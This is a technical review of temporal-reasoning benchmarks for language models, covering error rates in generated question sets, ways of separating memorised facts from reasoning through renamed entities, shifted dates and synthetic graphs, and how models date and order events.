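ChronoQG's templates and their rewritten versions are supposed to mean the same thing, but their average BLEU-4 score against each other is only 0.08. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reference questions, which may be why it beats two more capable models. Questions with several conditions score lower, perhaps partly because a longer question can be worded in more ways.

Human reviewers read 500 questions from each of ChronoQG's four sets and rated how faithfully each question expressed its facts and time conditions. The sets' average ratings ranged from 4.69 to 4.83 out of 5. An average of 4.69 could mean that many questions have slight flaws, or that about 8% are completely wrong and the rest are perfect. A count of wrong questions would show which is true.

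### Errors in published question sets

Kim and colleagues counted errors in TDBench, where GPT-4o translates each SQL query into an English question. They compared 130 questions with their queries and found that 91.5% matched. With such a small sample, the true error rate could be from about 5% to 15%.

Not all of these errors make the gold answer wrong. The most common error was changing "prime ministers of Japan" to "Japanese prime minister", which normally leaves the answer unchanged. Shortening "November 1st" to "November" is more serious, because the officeholder can change during the month. Mistakes in date arithmetic affected fewer than 1% of the questions.

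A correctly translated question can still be paired with the wrong answer. The first version of the TDBench paper includes an example question about which emperor of Japan began his reign before October 2019 and ended it after 26 August 2024. The paper gives Akihito as the answer, although the same example dates the end of his reign to 1 May 2019. This may only be a slip in the paper, but rerunning the query would reveal it.

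For TIME, Wei and colleagues had people review 1,071 items, 30 to 40 from each task in each of its three collections. The generated items agreed with the reviewed versions 89.13% of the time. Qian and colleagues checked 570 pairs of questions and claims from TNR, repeating the review until they found no more problems. This improved the sample, but they didn't report how many faults they found on the first reading, so there is no error rate for the other 93,000 or so pairs.

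Missing answers can do more damage than bad wording. In *Let the Agent Search*, Lv, Yang and colleagues (2026) used questions that TimelineKGQA had generated from the CronQuestions graph to test a system that searches a graph repeatedly. One question was who played for Burnley from 1960 to 1968. The answer key lists only Willie Morgan, but the system found Andy Lochhead, whose entry in the graph has exactly those dates. The key is probably incomplete because the generator started from one fact and didn't look for others that fit.

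Lv and colleagues reviewed all the answers that the official scoring marked wrong. On questions that need one fact, 371 of the 406 answers marked wrong were correct, and counting them would raise the system's score from 83.1% to 98.5%. On questions that need two facts, 226 of 1,012 were correct, and counting them would raise the score from 63.2% to 71.4%.

These corrections could change a ranking. The official results on one-fact questions put the system well behind a competitor, Temp-R1, which scored 96.0%. Nobody gave Temp-R1's errors the same review, so it isn't clear which system is better. The review covered only answers marked wrong, so it couldn't find wrong answers that were marked right.

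Question sets without a temporal focus have similar faults. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 sets based on knowledge graphs and judged 57% correct on average. The survey *It's High Time* (2025) describes crowdsourced temporal sets as small but high in quality, and automatic ones as larger but noisier. But human answers can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 questions from WebQSP, a widely used set answered by paid workers, and found only 52 correct. Some answers had gone out of date, including one that named Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as the current president of Peru.

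Zhang and colleagues then built their own set, KGQAGen-10k, and found that 96% of a sample of 300 questions were accurate. Cattaneo and colleagues later reported that 9.4% of the test questions in KGQAGen-10k contain the answer. Checking whether the answers are true can easily miss this fault.

Open-book tests also need a check that the answer matches the evidence, because the two may come from different sources. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) describes this problem in InfoSeek, a set of questions about images that takes its answers from Wikidata and its evidence from Wikipedia. For the weight of a McLaren car, the answer is 1,302 kg, but the article gives 1,301 kg. Dates can disagree in the same way.

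### The ceiling that errors impose

Errors in a question set limit the score that even a perfect model can reach. Suppose 8.5% of the questions are mistranslated and a perfect reasoner loses credit on every one of them. It would score 91.5%. More generally, if *e* is the share of faulty questions, *a* is the model's accuracy on the sound ones and *g* is the share of faulty ones on which it still gets credit, then

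score = *a*(1 − *e*) + *ge*

A model that scores above the ceiling must be getting credit for some faulty questions. It may have guessed their intended meaning or memorised the expected answers.

Small differences between models near the ceiling therefore mean little. At this error rate, about 525 of TDBench's 6,177 Wikipedia questions would be faulty. A model could gain a lead of one percentage point by getting credit on about 62 more of the faulty questions than another model, without being any better at reasoning about time. TDBench's real ceiling is probably above 91.5%, since many of its mistranslations are harmless, but finding out how far above would require checking more questions.

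### A practical audit

An audit should start with a program that reruns every query on the full graph and compares all the results with the gold answers. *WorkSurface-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on office data, likewise checked every gold answer automatically before three people independently reviewed the same 200 tasks. Rerunning the queries would have caught the missing Burnley player, but people or another model still have to check the wording.

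The number of questions reviewers need to read depends on how precisely they want to estimate the error rate. If they find no faults in a random sample of *n* questions, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. *RealCompanion* (2026), a test based on long conversations, reports no faults in 119 items that an automatic check had passed, which by this rule puts the rate of missed faults below roughly 2.5%.

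| Questions read | Upper limit if none is faulty | Margin of error if 8.5% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | ±7 points |
| 150 | 2% | ±4.5 points |
| 300 | 1% | ±3 points |
| 600 | 0.5% | ±2 points |

A simple random sample may contain very few questions of a rare type. A sample of 60 from each of the seven types in the previous section would total 420 questions, or 21 hours for each reviewer at three minutes a question. Comparisons of two intervals warrant a larger sample because the verifier had the most trouble with them. The overall error rate should then weight each type by its share of the full set. If "first" and "last" questions make up a third of the set and 9% of them are faulty, compared with 3% of the rest, the overall rate is 5%.

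Two reviewers should read each question independently and check the following:

1. What time condition does the question express? The reviewer writes this down before seeing the template or query, then compares them.
2. Could a careful reader understand a boundary or unit differently, as with "between" or "per month"?
3. Does the key include every answer that fits the question as worded?
4. Does the question contain the answer or an obvious clue to it?
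5. In an open-book test, does the supplied text support the gold answer?

Reviewers should also look outside the main sample. They should read the questions that the verifier discarded, to see how many were sound, and the questions that every strong model got wrong, because those are the most likely to have a faulty key. When reviewers find a fault, they should trace it to the template, prompt or query that caused it, and then correct every other question with the same origin.

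## Separating reasoning about time from memory of the facts

Even a clearly worded question with a correct answer key can fail to test reasoning, because the model may recall the answer. Supplying the facts in the prompt doesn't fully solve this, since a model that has memorized a football club's history can name the right coach without comparing the dates in the prompt.

In *Test of Time*, Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with a list of Chelsea's head coaches. They asked Gemini Advanced, a Google model, who coached the team before Pochettino, then repeated the question with the names replaced by labels.

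| Coach | Label | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Pochettino | E5 | July 2023 to May 2024 |
| Potter | E4 | September 2022 to April 2023 |
| Tuchel | E3 | January 2021 to September 2022 |
| Lampard | E2 | July 2019 to January 2021, and April 2023 to June 2023 |
| Sarri | E1 | July 2018 to June 2019 |

With the real names, the model correctly chose Lampard, who returned for a short second spell in 2023. With the labels, it chose E4 (Potter) instead of E2 (Lampard). Fatemi and colleagues suggest that it relied on its knowledge of Chelsea when it saw the real names.

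That may be true, but a single example can't establish it, and the labels in this one are misleading. They run in order from E1 to E5, so E4 looks like the natural answer to a question about who came before E5. Labels in the test questions, such as E92 and E69, don't suggest an answer in this way.

### How much of a score comes from memory

Any question set based on Wikidata is likely to be contaminated, meaning that its facts or questions appear in a model's training data. In *UnSeenTimeQA*, Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2024) asked three people to search the web for the answers to questions from TempReason and two similar sets, TimeQA and MenatQA. The searchers found between 88% and 98.8% of the answers, looking at no more than five articles per question.

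The researchers then gave GPT-4 the same kind of question in four ways. It received the question alone, with the relevant Wikipedia article, or with one of two altered versions of that article. In the first version, they replaced the answer, so that Lionel Messi played for "FC Aftermath" in 2010 and FC Aftermath became the gold answer. In the second, they also replaced the person, so that both the article and the question were about "Teo Tsiuri". Each row of the table covers 150 questions.

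| Questions | Question alone | Original article | Answer replaced | Answer and person replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeQA, easy | 44% | 74% | 52% | 46% |
| TimeQA, hard | 39% | 71% | 56% | 37% |
| TempReason, about a date | 40% | 66% | 28% | 32% |
| TempReason, about another event | 35% | 69% | 40% | 37% |
| MenatQA, changed time range | 39% | 80% | 53% | 41% |
| MenatQA, shuffled article | 35% | 75% | 57% | 43% |

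Uddin and colleagues conclude from the similarity of the first and last columns that GPT-4 was answering from memory instead of reasoning. This doesn't follow, because GPT-4 must have found the last column's answers in the article. No Teo Tsiuri ever played for FC Aftermath, so GPT-4 couldn't have remembered them.

The drop of 28 to 39 points between the original article and the fully altered one is better evidence, but it probably still overstates the role of memory. If the main problem were a conflict between the article and facts GPT-4 had memorized, replacing the person as well should have helped, since GPT-4 has no memorized facts about Tsiuri. Instead, accuracy fell further in five of the six rows. The researchers replaced only exact matches of each name, so an altered article can switch between two names for one person. They checked by hand and judged such cases negligible, but unfamiliar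 names may also make an article harder to follow.

### Renaming the entities

Xiong, Payani and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Learn Temporal Reasoning*, renamed entities when building their question set, TGQA. They divided YAGO11k, a temporal knowledge graph drawn from YAGO, into small graphs, each containing one entity, its neighbours up to three links away and the events between them. GPT-3.5 then gave every entity a new name of the same type that did not already occur in YAGO11k.

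GPT-3.5 also wrote a story from each graph, and a program generated the questions and answers from the same graph. In one story, John Thompson owns a company called Pearl Network from 1942 to 1967 and is married to Sophia Parker from 1947 to 1953. A true-or-false question asks whether he owned the company for longer than the marriage lasted.

Renaming is easy, but checking the stories takes work. GPT-3.5 tended to leave out end dates until the researchers listed the start and end of each fact separately. They then asked GPT-3.5 when each event in the finished story happened, and read the story themselves if an answer was wrong. They also checked all the test stories by hand.

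When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4 gave exactly the right answer to 82.1% of a sample of 1,000 TGQA questions and 66.2% of the easy TimeQA questions, which use real names. The two datasets also have different stories and questions, so this comparison can't show the effect of renaming. A version of TGQA with the original names would have allowed a direct test.

Fatemi and colleagues have three objections to TGQA:

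- A model might guess the original entities from the facts around them.
- A replacement could be the name of a real person or place, which would make the story false or absurd.
- GPT-3.5 might introduce errors when it copies the facts into a story.

The researchers' checks largely answer the objection about copying. Real names are a problem mainly when they are distinctive. Many people are named John Thompson, so a false story about one of them contradicts no particular fact, but a story in which Napoleon owns Pearl Network would contradict what the model remembers. How easily a model could guess the original entities depends on what else the renaming leaves unchanged, especially the dates.

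### Moving the dates

Suppose Velden were a real town and its history were in a model's training data. The table shows the example graph first with new names, then with both new names and every date moved back by 28 years.

| Original fact | Renamed | Renamed, 28 years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Ines Roth, mayor of Velden, 1998–2004 | Ada Lind, mayor of Osmere, 1998–2004 | Ada Lind, mayor of Osmere, 1970–1976 |
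| Karl Moen, mayor of Velden, 2004–2010 | Tom Berg, mayor of Osmere, 2004–2010 | Tom Berg, mayor of Osmere, 1976–1982 |
| Lea Stahl, mayor of Velden, 2010–2016 | Eva Holt, mayor of Osmere, 2010–2016 | Eva Holt, mayor of Osmere, 1982–1988 |
| Karl Moen, chair of Harbour Board, 2002–2007 | Tom Berg, chair of Quay Trust, 2002–2007 | Tom Berg, chair of Quay Trust, 1974–1979 |
| Lea Stahl, member of Council, 2003–2010 | Eva Holt, member of Assembly, 2003–2010 | Eva Holt, member of Assembly, 1975–1982 |
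| Velden Bridge, opening, 2006 | Osmere Bridge, opening, 2006 | Osmere Bridge, opening, 1978 |

If only the names are changed, a model might still identify the subject from the dates. It might recognise a town that changed its mayor in 2004 and 2010 and opened a bridge in 2006, and then remember who was mayor at the time. The disguised Chelsea list has the same weakness, because very few clubs had a coach who left in January 2021 and returned from April to June 2023.

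Moving every date by the same amount breaks this link but preserves the order and duration of events. The bridge still opens during Berg's term, and Berg still holds both posts for three years. Only the answers to "when" questions change, by exactly 28 years. The shift also helps detect when a model is relying on memory. If the prompt says the bridge opened in 1978 but the model answers 2006, the original date, it has probably recognised the town.

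The pattern of the facts remains, so a model could in principle identify Velden from three consecutive six-year terms and a second mayor who already chaired a board. The risk is greater for well-known sequences, such as a country's presidents.

Moving the dates can also create problems. It can put a website's launch in 1970, before the web existed, and a question about who was mayor "during the Second World War" fails unless the war's dates move too. If the graph records days, a move by whole years can change a duration by one day because of leap years. Between 1901 and 2099, a move of 28 years avoids this and keeps each date on the same day of the week.

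Xiong and colleagues shifted dates in the graphs they used to train Llama 2, though not to test memory. They also replaced names, removed irrelevant facts and reworded some relations. Together, these changes raised the model's share of exact answers on TGQA from 75.3% to 79.7%. The study didn't test the effect of shifting dates separately.

### Graphs without real facts

A more thorough solution is to invent the facts. In the synthetic part of Test of Time, a program creates each question as follows:

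1. It generates a network of 5 to 30 entities, using one of seven methods.
2. It gives each entity a code and each link between one and three coded relations. It also sets whether each relation can have one holder or many.
3. It adds start and end years that respect these limits and writes each fact as a sentence, such as "E11 was the R21 of E23 from 1983 to 1985."
4. It chooses one of eight question types and samples facts until they allow a proper question of that type.

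Six of the methods produce artificial networks. The seventh takes an entity from Wikidata, along with its neighbours and the dated facts between them, and replaces all the names and relations with codes. These extracts keep the real dates, but they would be much harder for a model to recognise than a renamed story, because the codes don't show whether a relation means "mayor of" or "married to".

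The program made ten questions for each combination of network and question type, or 560 in all. Presenting the facts in five different orders brought the total to 2,800.

| Network | How its entities are linked | Average number of facts | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every entity to every other | 620 | 40.25% | 51.00% |
| Stochastic block model | In clusters, with one probability of a link inside a cluster and another between clusters | 368 | 50.75% | 61.75% |
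| Erdős–Rényi | Each pair with the same probability | 316 | 48.75% | 62.25% |
| Barabási–Albert | New entities mostly to those with many links | 144 | 63.25% | 72.00% |
| Scale-free | A few entities have most of the links | 53 | 75.25% | 86.00% |
| Star | All entities to one in the centre | 34 | 80.25% | 81.75% |
| Anonymised Wikidata extract | As in Wikidata | 25 | 92.00% | 94.00% |

These results date from the summer of 2024, so they don't show what current models can do. Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) tested Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro in the first version of the paper. The ICLR 2025 conference version added GPT-4o and Mistral Large. One sentence in the first version gives GPT-4's range as 20.33% to 90.83%, but its results table matches the figures above.

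Accuracy falls almost steadily as the number of facts rises. Fatemi and colleagues argue that the shape of the network matters too, because GPT-4o did better on scale-free networks than on stars even though the scale-free networks had more facts. That difference is only about four points and could easily be chance, since each percentage comes from 80 different questions asked five times. The large differences are more reliable. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 51.07% on complete networks and 88.72% on the Wikidata extracts in an expanded set of about 50,000 questions, close to its 52.50% and 87.50% on the smaller set.

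The type of question also made a large difference:

| Question type | Velden equivalent | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of an event | When did Moen become mayor of Velden? | 89.43% | 96.86% |
| Duration | How long was Moen's first term as mayor? | 80.00% | 88.86% |
| First or last | Who was the first mayor? | 67.71% | 73.71% |
| At the time of another event | Who was mayor when Moen became chair of the Harbour Board? | 67.14% | 75.71% |
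| At a given time | Who was mayor in 2012? | 65.43% | 71.43% |
| Count in a period | How many people were mayor between 2003 and 2008? | 61.43% | 63.71% |
| Before or after | Who was mayor immediately before Moen? | 55.43% | 64.00% |
| Timeline | List the mayors in order. | 28.29% | 38.57% |

Fatemi and colleagues conclude that questions needing one fact are easier than questions needing several, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-4 did worse on "at a given time" questions, which they class as needing one fact, than on three types they class as needing several. A simpler explanation may be how easily a model can find the right sentence. "When did Moen become mayor of Velden?" contains both names in the relevant sentence, "Moen was the mayor of Velden", while "Who was mayor in 2012?" requires checking the dates of every mayor.

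Timeline questions are hard partly because one missing name makes the whole answer wrong. GPT-4 listed too few entities about half the time.

The order of the facts shouldn't matter, since each sentence is complete in itself, but it did. Averaged over the five models, accuracy was:

| Order of the facts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 58.82% |
| By start date, then relation | 59.57% |
| By start date, then target | 61.36% |
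| By relation, then start date | 64.86% |
| By target, then start date | 71.95% |

The target is the last entity in each sentence, such as Velden in "Moen was the mayor of Velden". Sorting by target puts all the facts about Velden together, which probably makes the mayors easier to compare. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 45.71% with the facts in random order and 73.57% with them sorted by target, while GPT-4 gained only about two points and did best with the facts sorted by relation. Two tests with the same questions can therefore rank models differently if they list the facts in a different order.

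Test of Time also has 1,850 questions about calculating with dates and times. They are based on problems that 15 people helped to collect, and a program fills in new numbers for each question. GPT-4 correctly answered 88% of the time-zone questions but only 16% of the questions about the time between two dates. About a fifth of its wrong answers to those were off by at most one day.

Newer models have faced similar puzzles. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs via Difficulty-controlled and Dynamic Test Generation*, tested eight models trained to reason at length. Their program states some of the Allen relations between a set of events and asks for one that follows from them. It sets the difficulty in advance with the formula

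difficulty = *n*^1.75 × *w*

where *n* is the number of events and *w* is the average weight of the stated relations. "Before" has a weight of 1 and "overlaps" a weight of 2. With an average weight of 1.46, three events give a difficulty of about 10 and ten events give about 82. Accuracy fell closely in line with this measure across 1,200 puzzles, with a correlation of about −0.96. Mid-sized models also often reached the right answer through invalid steps, at a rate of about 28%. Invented facts keep out remembered answers, but they can't stop a model from guessing.

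### Practice with the question format

Using invented facts also doesn't prevent a model from being trained on questions of the same kind. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) trained six small models on Test of Time and on TRAM, a collection of multiple-choice questions about time. They divided both sets into calculation questions and questions about order and meaning. Training on one type of question raised accuracy on new questions of that type from the same set by 6.8 to 23.1 percentage points. Accuracy on the matching type in the other set changed by between −3.2 and +1.1 points.

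If a model's training data included questions from the Test of Time program, the model could score well on new questions from the same program without being better at reasoning about time elsewhere. The models tested had at most 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may transfer more of what they learn. A test maker can reduce the risk by changing the wording and question types as well as the facts.

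Abbood and colleagues go further and argue that current tests mostly reward knowledge of how time usually works. They trained the models on 428 hard logic and mathematics problems, which improved those skills but did not change accuracy on questions about time. Training on questions about time raised their estimates of the models' knowledge more than their estimates of logical skill. This second finding depends on GPT-4o's ratings of how much knowledge each question requires. GPT-4o rated the need for everyday knowledge much higher than a second model did, apparently because it counted knowledge the prompt already supplied. With the second model's ratings, knowledge of social science still improved the most.

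### Invented events

Coded facts read like database entries. For UnSeenTimeQA, Uddin and colleagues instead wrote ordinary descriptions of packages moving between places by truck and plane. They took ten delivery plans, each with 25 to 33 events, from a type of problem used in planning competitions and gave every event a random duration. A program tracks each package, so it can answer questions such as "Where is package p0 at 10:53 PM?" Other questions ask where a package is two hours after a given time, or where it would be if a truck were late.

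The set has 10,800 questions at four levels of difficulty. The easiest descriptions give each event's start and end, and the next level gives its start and duration. The two hard levels give only durations, with events happening one after another or partly at the same time. For example, a truck whose two packages take 20 and 30 minutes to load can leave after 50 minutes if workers load them in turn, but after 30 if they load both at once.

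| Level | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end times | 92.62% | 93.66% | 100% |
| Start times and durations | 89.88% | 92.92% | 100% |
| Durations, in sequence | 38.38% | 49.77% | 93.33% |
| Durations, partly at once | 39.66% | 42.85% | 84.44% |

The figures for people come from three reviewers who each answered 15 questions per level. In a sample of GPT-4o's errors at the hardest level, 70% came from treating simultaneous events as if they had happened one after another.

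These models are from 2024, but the first row is still informative. GPT-4o correctly answered more than 90% of questions about events it could not have seen, as long as the text gave their times. Its problems at the harder levels came from losing track of long calculations. But the set tests only a narrow part of temporal reasoning, because everything happens within about a day, the wording comes from templates, and there are no careers or terms of office.

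### New facts and predicted facts

Test makers can keep real names and still prevent models from answering from memory by asking about events that happened after a model's training data ended. But these questions soon go out of date, because newer models are trained on data that covers the events. Uddin and colleagues took 150 questions, with answers correct in 2023, from each of three such sets: FreshQA, RealtimeQA and TAQA. They compared a version of GPT-4 whose knowledge ended in September 2021 with one whose knowledge ended in December 2023. Without any supporting text, the newer version answered 2 to 2.8 times as many questions correctly. Tests of this kind therefore need a steady supply of new questions, and RealtimeQA stopped adding them in January 2024.

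In *Beyond Known Facts*, Amalvy and Huang (2026) avoid waiting for new facts by predicting them. They took about 1.6 million dated facts from a recent version of YAGO and used the program TLogic to find patterns, such as which events tend to follow the end of someone's leadership. They then used TLogic to generate facts for each day of 2026 and removed impossible ones, such as a city becoming someone's doctoral adviser or a player leaving a team without having joined it. They used Llama 3.3 to turn the remaining 4,209 facts into short news reports, at a total cost of $9.88.

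The task is to extract facts from the reports, not to answer questions about them. Amalvy and Huang compared reports of predicted facts with reports that Llama wrote in the same way about real facts from 2022. They tested Mistral 7B, a small model, alone and as part of EDC, an extraction system that also uses GPT-3.5. The table shows F1 scores under the strictest rule, which requires every part of a fact to match.

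| Reports | EDC | Mistral 7B alone |
|---|---|---|
| One real fact from 2022 | 72.90 | 67.87 |
| The same, with the year changed to 2026 | 72.16 | 65.85 |
| One predicted fact from 2026 | 70.08 | 61.88 |
| The same, with the year changed to 2022 | 70.45 | 64.72 |
| Several real facts from 2022 | 85.29 | 84.15 |
| Several predicted facts from 2026 | 84.30 | 83.01 |

With one fact per report, EDC scored 2.82 points lower on the predicted facts and Mistral scored about 6 points lower. Changing only the year accounts for 2 to 3 of Mistral's 6 points, so the unfamiliar date caused part of the drop. Moving the dates in a graph could lower scores in the same way, so test makers would do well to try several shifts. With several facts per report, the drops were only about one point and could be due to chance.

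Memory may explain the rest of the drop, as Amalvy and Huang suggest, but predicted facts may also be stranger than real ones. On past data, TLogic had a correct answer among its top ten only 43% of the time. Some reports are also odd. For example, one dated 2 January 2026 describes events from 6 to 10 January in the past tense.

Predicted facts also go out of date. Most of 2026 has passed, and the training data of future models may include both the real events and the published predictions. The method can easily produce a new set of predictions for a later year.

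### Choosing a design for the claim

Synthetic questions, such as which entity was the R17 of E69, are unlike the questions people need answered. Replacing names with codes removes knowledge that a sensible reader would use, for example that a town normally has one mayor at a time. Fatemi and colleagues also acknowledge that their facts always have explicit dates in a single sentence, while real documents often spread this information out. Few real questions involve 620 facts about 17 entities. GPT-4's 92% on the Wikidata extracts is probably a better guide to its performance on questions about someone's career than its 40% on complete networks.

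The usual argument for synthetic questions is that only they isolate reasoning, because a correct answer about a real entity such as Chelsea may always come from memory. This is a good reason to use them for claims about reasoning, but it doesn't mean their scores predict how a model will do with real documents. Test makers interested in both can ask the same questions about the same real facts in three versions: with the original names, with new names, and with new names and moved dates. If accuracy on the three versions is 90%, 89% and 88%, memory adds little. If it is 90%, 75% and 65%, much of the original score probably depends on recognising the facts, provided the new names and dates aren't harder in themselves.

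| Claim about a model | Suitable design |
|---|---|
| It can work out orders and dates from facts in the prompt. | Synthetic graphs or invented events, newly generated |
| Its score on real facts doesn't depend on memory. | The same questions with original names, new names and moved dates |
| It can handle real reports of recent events. | Facts newer than its training data, with the reports supplied |
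| It can extract facts it has never seen. | Predicted facts, with real facts in similar texts for comparison |
| It knows when real events happened. | Real names and no supporting text, after checking that it knows the events |

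## Testing whether a model dates and orders events correctly

Tests that use real names and no supporting text measure whether a model knows when events happened and can use that knowledge. In 2025, models that had to answer without reasoning first often put events in the wrong order, even when they could give the right year for each. Two models that reasoned before answering sorted lists of up to 43 US presidents without a mistake.

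### Four kinds of test

| Test | Example from Velden | What it requires | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating | In which year did Velden Bridge open? | One date | Share of dates that match, or distance from the right date |
| Comparing two events | Did the bridge open before Stahl became mayor? | The order, but not the dates | Accuracy, with 50% for guessing |
| Sorting | Put these five events in order. | An order that is right for every pair | Share of lists fully right, or a rank correlation |
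| Placing an event in a period | Did the bridge open while Moen was mayor? | The start and the end of the period | Accuracy, with 50% for guessing |

*Machine Reading of Historical Events* (Honovich, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2020) points out that knowing the dates of events is enough to order them, but not the reverse. It also notes that the vocabulary of a text hints at its period, with "spacecraft" suggesting an event after 1900 and "sword" an earlier one. A model could put two such events in order without knowing when either happened, so a correct comparison is weaker evidence of knowledge than a correct date.

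Checking whether an event falls within a period takes two comparisons, one with the start and one with the end. Checking whether several periods all overlap takes only one, because they do if the latest start is no later than the earliest end. In Velden, for Moen's term as mayor, Moen's time as chair and Stahl's time on the Council, the latest start is 2004 and the earliest end is 2007, so all three were under way between those years.

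### Scoring a sorted list

Suppose a model has to sort five events from the example graph:

1. Moen becomes chair of the Harbour Board (2002).
2. Stahl joins the Council (2003).
3. Moen becomes mayor (2004).
4. Velden Bridge opens (2006).
5. Stahl becomes mayor (2010).

If the model swaps the third and fourth events, the list is wrong and its exact-match score is 0. Kendall's tau gives credit for the rest. It compares every pair of events in the model's order with the same pair in the right order:

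τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all pairs

Five events form ten pairs, and the swap reverses only one pair, so τ = (9 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.8. A perfect list scores 1, a reversed list scores −1, and random lists average 0. If no events are tied, τ is twice the share of correctly ordered pairs, minus 1, so a τ of 0.8 means that 90% of the pairs are in the right order.

Exact match is much stricter, and it gets stricter as lists grow. A list of *n* events is fully right only if all *n* − 1 pairs of neighbouring events are in the right order. If a model orders each such pair correctly with probability *q*, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole list right with probability *q*ⁿ⁻¹:

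| Accuracy on neighbouring pairs | 5 events | 8 events | 20 events | 50 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 93% | 83% | 61% |
| 95% | 81% | 70% | 38% | 8% |
| 90% | 66% | 48% | 14% | 0.6% |

A model can therefore get nearly every long list wrong even if it rarely misorders a given pair of events. The table assumes that mistakes are independent. Real ones aren't, since one misplaced event can put several pairs in the wrong order, but the table still shows roughly how large the effect is.

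### Good dates, poor order

In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) compared six models' ability to date events with their ability to order them. They took major events between 1750 and 2023 from Wikipedia's pages about individual years and dropped every description that mentioned a year. For the dating test, they asked for the day, month or year of an event, using 3,000 events for each. For the ordering test, they showed a model two events and asked it to answer "True" or "False" to whether the first happened before the second.

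The table gives the results in percent. The fourth column is a calculation from the third, explained below.

| Model | Right day | Right year | Order expected from the dates | Right order, 5 years apart | Right order, 30 years apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 13.0 | 52.8 | 63.9 | 50.8 | 51.0 |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 32.9 | 70.5 | 74.9 | 36.8 | 42.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 24.6 | 62.9 | 69.8 | 57.5 | 74.4 |
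| Jamba 1.5 (52B) | 36.0 | 75.4 | 78.4 | 50.2 | 51.5 |
| Command R+ (104B) | 38.7 | 75.5 | 78.5 | 54.4 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4 | 56.3 | 77.0 | 79.6 | 64.0 | 79.4 |

Every model was much better at giving years than days. GPT-4 lost 27% of its accuracy when it had to give the day, and Llama lost 75%. But Qwen and Jamba did worse on months than on days, which is odd because anyone who knows the day of an event also knows its month. Part of the measured loss may therefore come from the format of the answers or from the program that read them.

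The models were worse at ordering events than their dating scores would suggest. Llama and Jamba did no better than guessing, even on events 30 years apart. Gemma did worse than guessing, probably because some of its answers contained neither "True" nor "False".

Wallat and colleagues also tested gaps of 0, 1, 10 and 100 years, but some of those results look like errors in the published table. Gemma, Qwen and Jamba each have exactly the same score at 1, 10 and 100 years, whereas GPT-4's score rises steadily from 56.9% at one year to 86.6% at 100 years.

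### Not knowing the dates, or not using them

The ordering mistakes could still come from wrong dates, and a short calculation shows how many those alone would cause. Suppose each of a model's dates has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 years. The error in the gap between two dates then has a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.07 years. For two events *d* years apart, the chance of getting the order wrong is

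P(wrong order) = Φ(−*d* ÷ 7.07)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Gap | Wrong order predicted | Wrong order by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 44% | 43% |
| 5 years | 24% | 36% |
| 10 years | 8% | 30% |
| 30 years | 0.001% | 21% |
| 100 years | practically 0% | 13% |

Errors of this kind should almost disappear when events are 30 years apart, but GPT-4 still got a fifth of those pairs wrong. The comparison is inconclusive because the normal distribution poorly describes how models misdate events. Under the assumed distribution, a model would name the exact year only about 8% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 77% of the time. Some of its remaining dates may be far off. Llama's worst answer was off by more than 300 years, which is enough to put two events in the wrong order at any gap in the table.

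A better calculation uses only the share of years that a model gets exactly right, *p*. If its knowledge of one event is independent of its knowledge of the other, it has both years right for *p*² of the pairs and should order all of those correctly. Guessing on the rest would give it half of them:

expected accuracy = *p*² + (1 − *p*²) ÷ 2

For GPT-4, the estimate is 0.593 + 0.407 ÷ 2, or 79.6%. This is low for events far apart in time, because a date that is wrong by a few years still puts them in the right order.

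All six models ordered events five years apart less accurately than expected. GPT-4 got 36% of these pairs wrong, and its wrong dates explain at most about 20 percentage points of that. The other 16 points must have another cause, most likely a failure to use dates the model could have given. Jamba is the clearest case, since it gave three quarters of the years correctly but ordered events no better than chance. When events were 30 years apart, GPT-4 and Qwen reached the expected accuracy, so wrong dates could explain their remaining mistakes.

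The prompt may be part of the cause, since it limited a model's answer to a single word, leaving no room to write down the two dates before comparing them.

### Sorting events the model has already dated

Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, designed a test that ruled out ignorance of the dates as a cause of errors. Their interest came from finance, where researchers check a forecasting method by running it on past data. A language model may already know what happened after the period being tested, and instructing it to use only information from before 2016 assumes that it can identify what came before 2016.

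GPT-4.1 was first asked to date more than 1,000 events of the twentieth century. The sorting test used only events that it dated correctly, one for each year of the century. GPT-4.1 then had to sort random selections from these 100 events, with 20 lists of each length. The third column below is calculated from tau.

| Events in the list | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order | Lists fully right |
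|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.88 | 94% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.88 | 94% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.87 | 93.5% | 0% |
| 50 | 0.81 | 90.5% | 0% |
| 100 | 0.66 | 83% | 0% |

As the lists grew from 5 to 20 events, the share of perfect lists fell from 45% to zero, while the share of correctly ordered pairs hardly changed. GPT-4.1 didn't get noticeably worse at telling which of two events came first, but longer lists gave it more pairs to get wrong. The five-event lists that contained a mistake had on average about one wrong pair, like the swap in the Velden example.

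The length of the list must have caused the extra mistakes at 50 and 100 events. Every list is a random selection from the same 100 events, so two events in a long list are on average as far apart in time as two in a short one.

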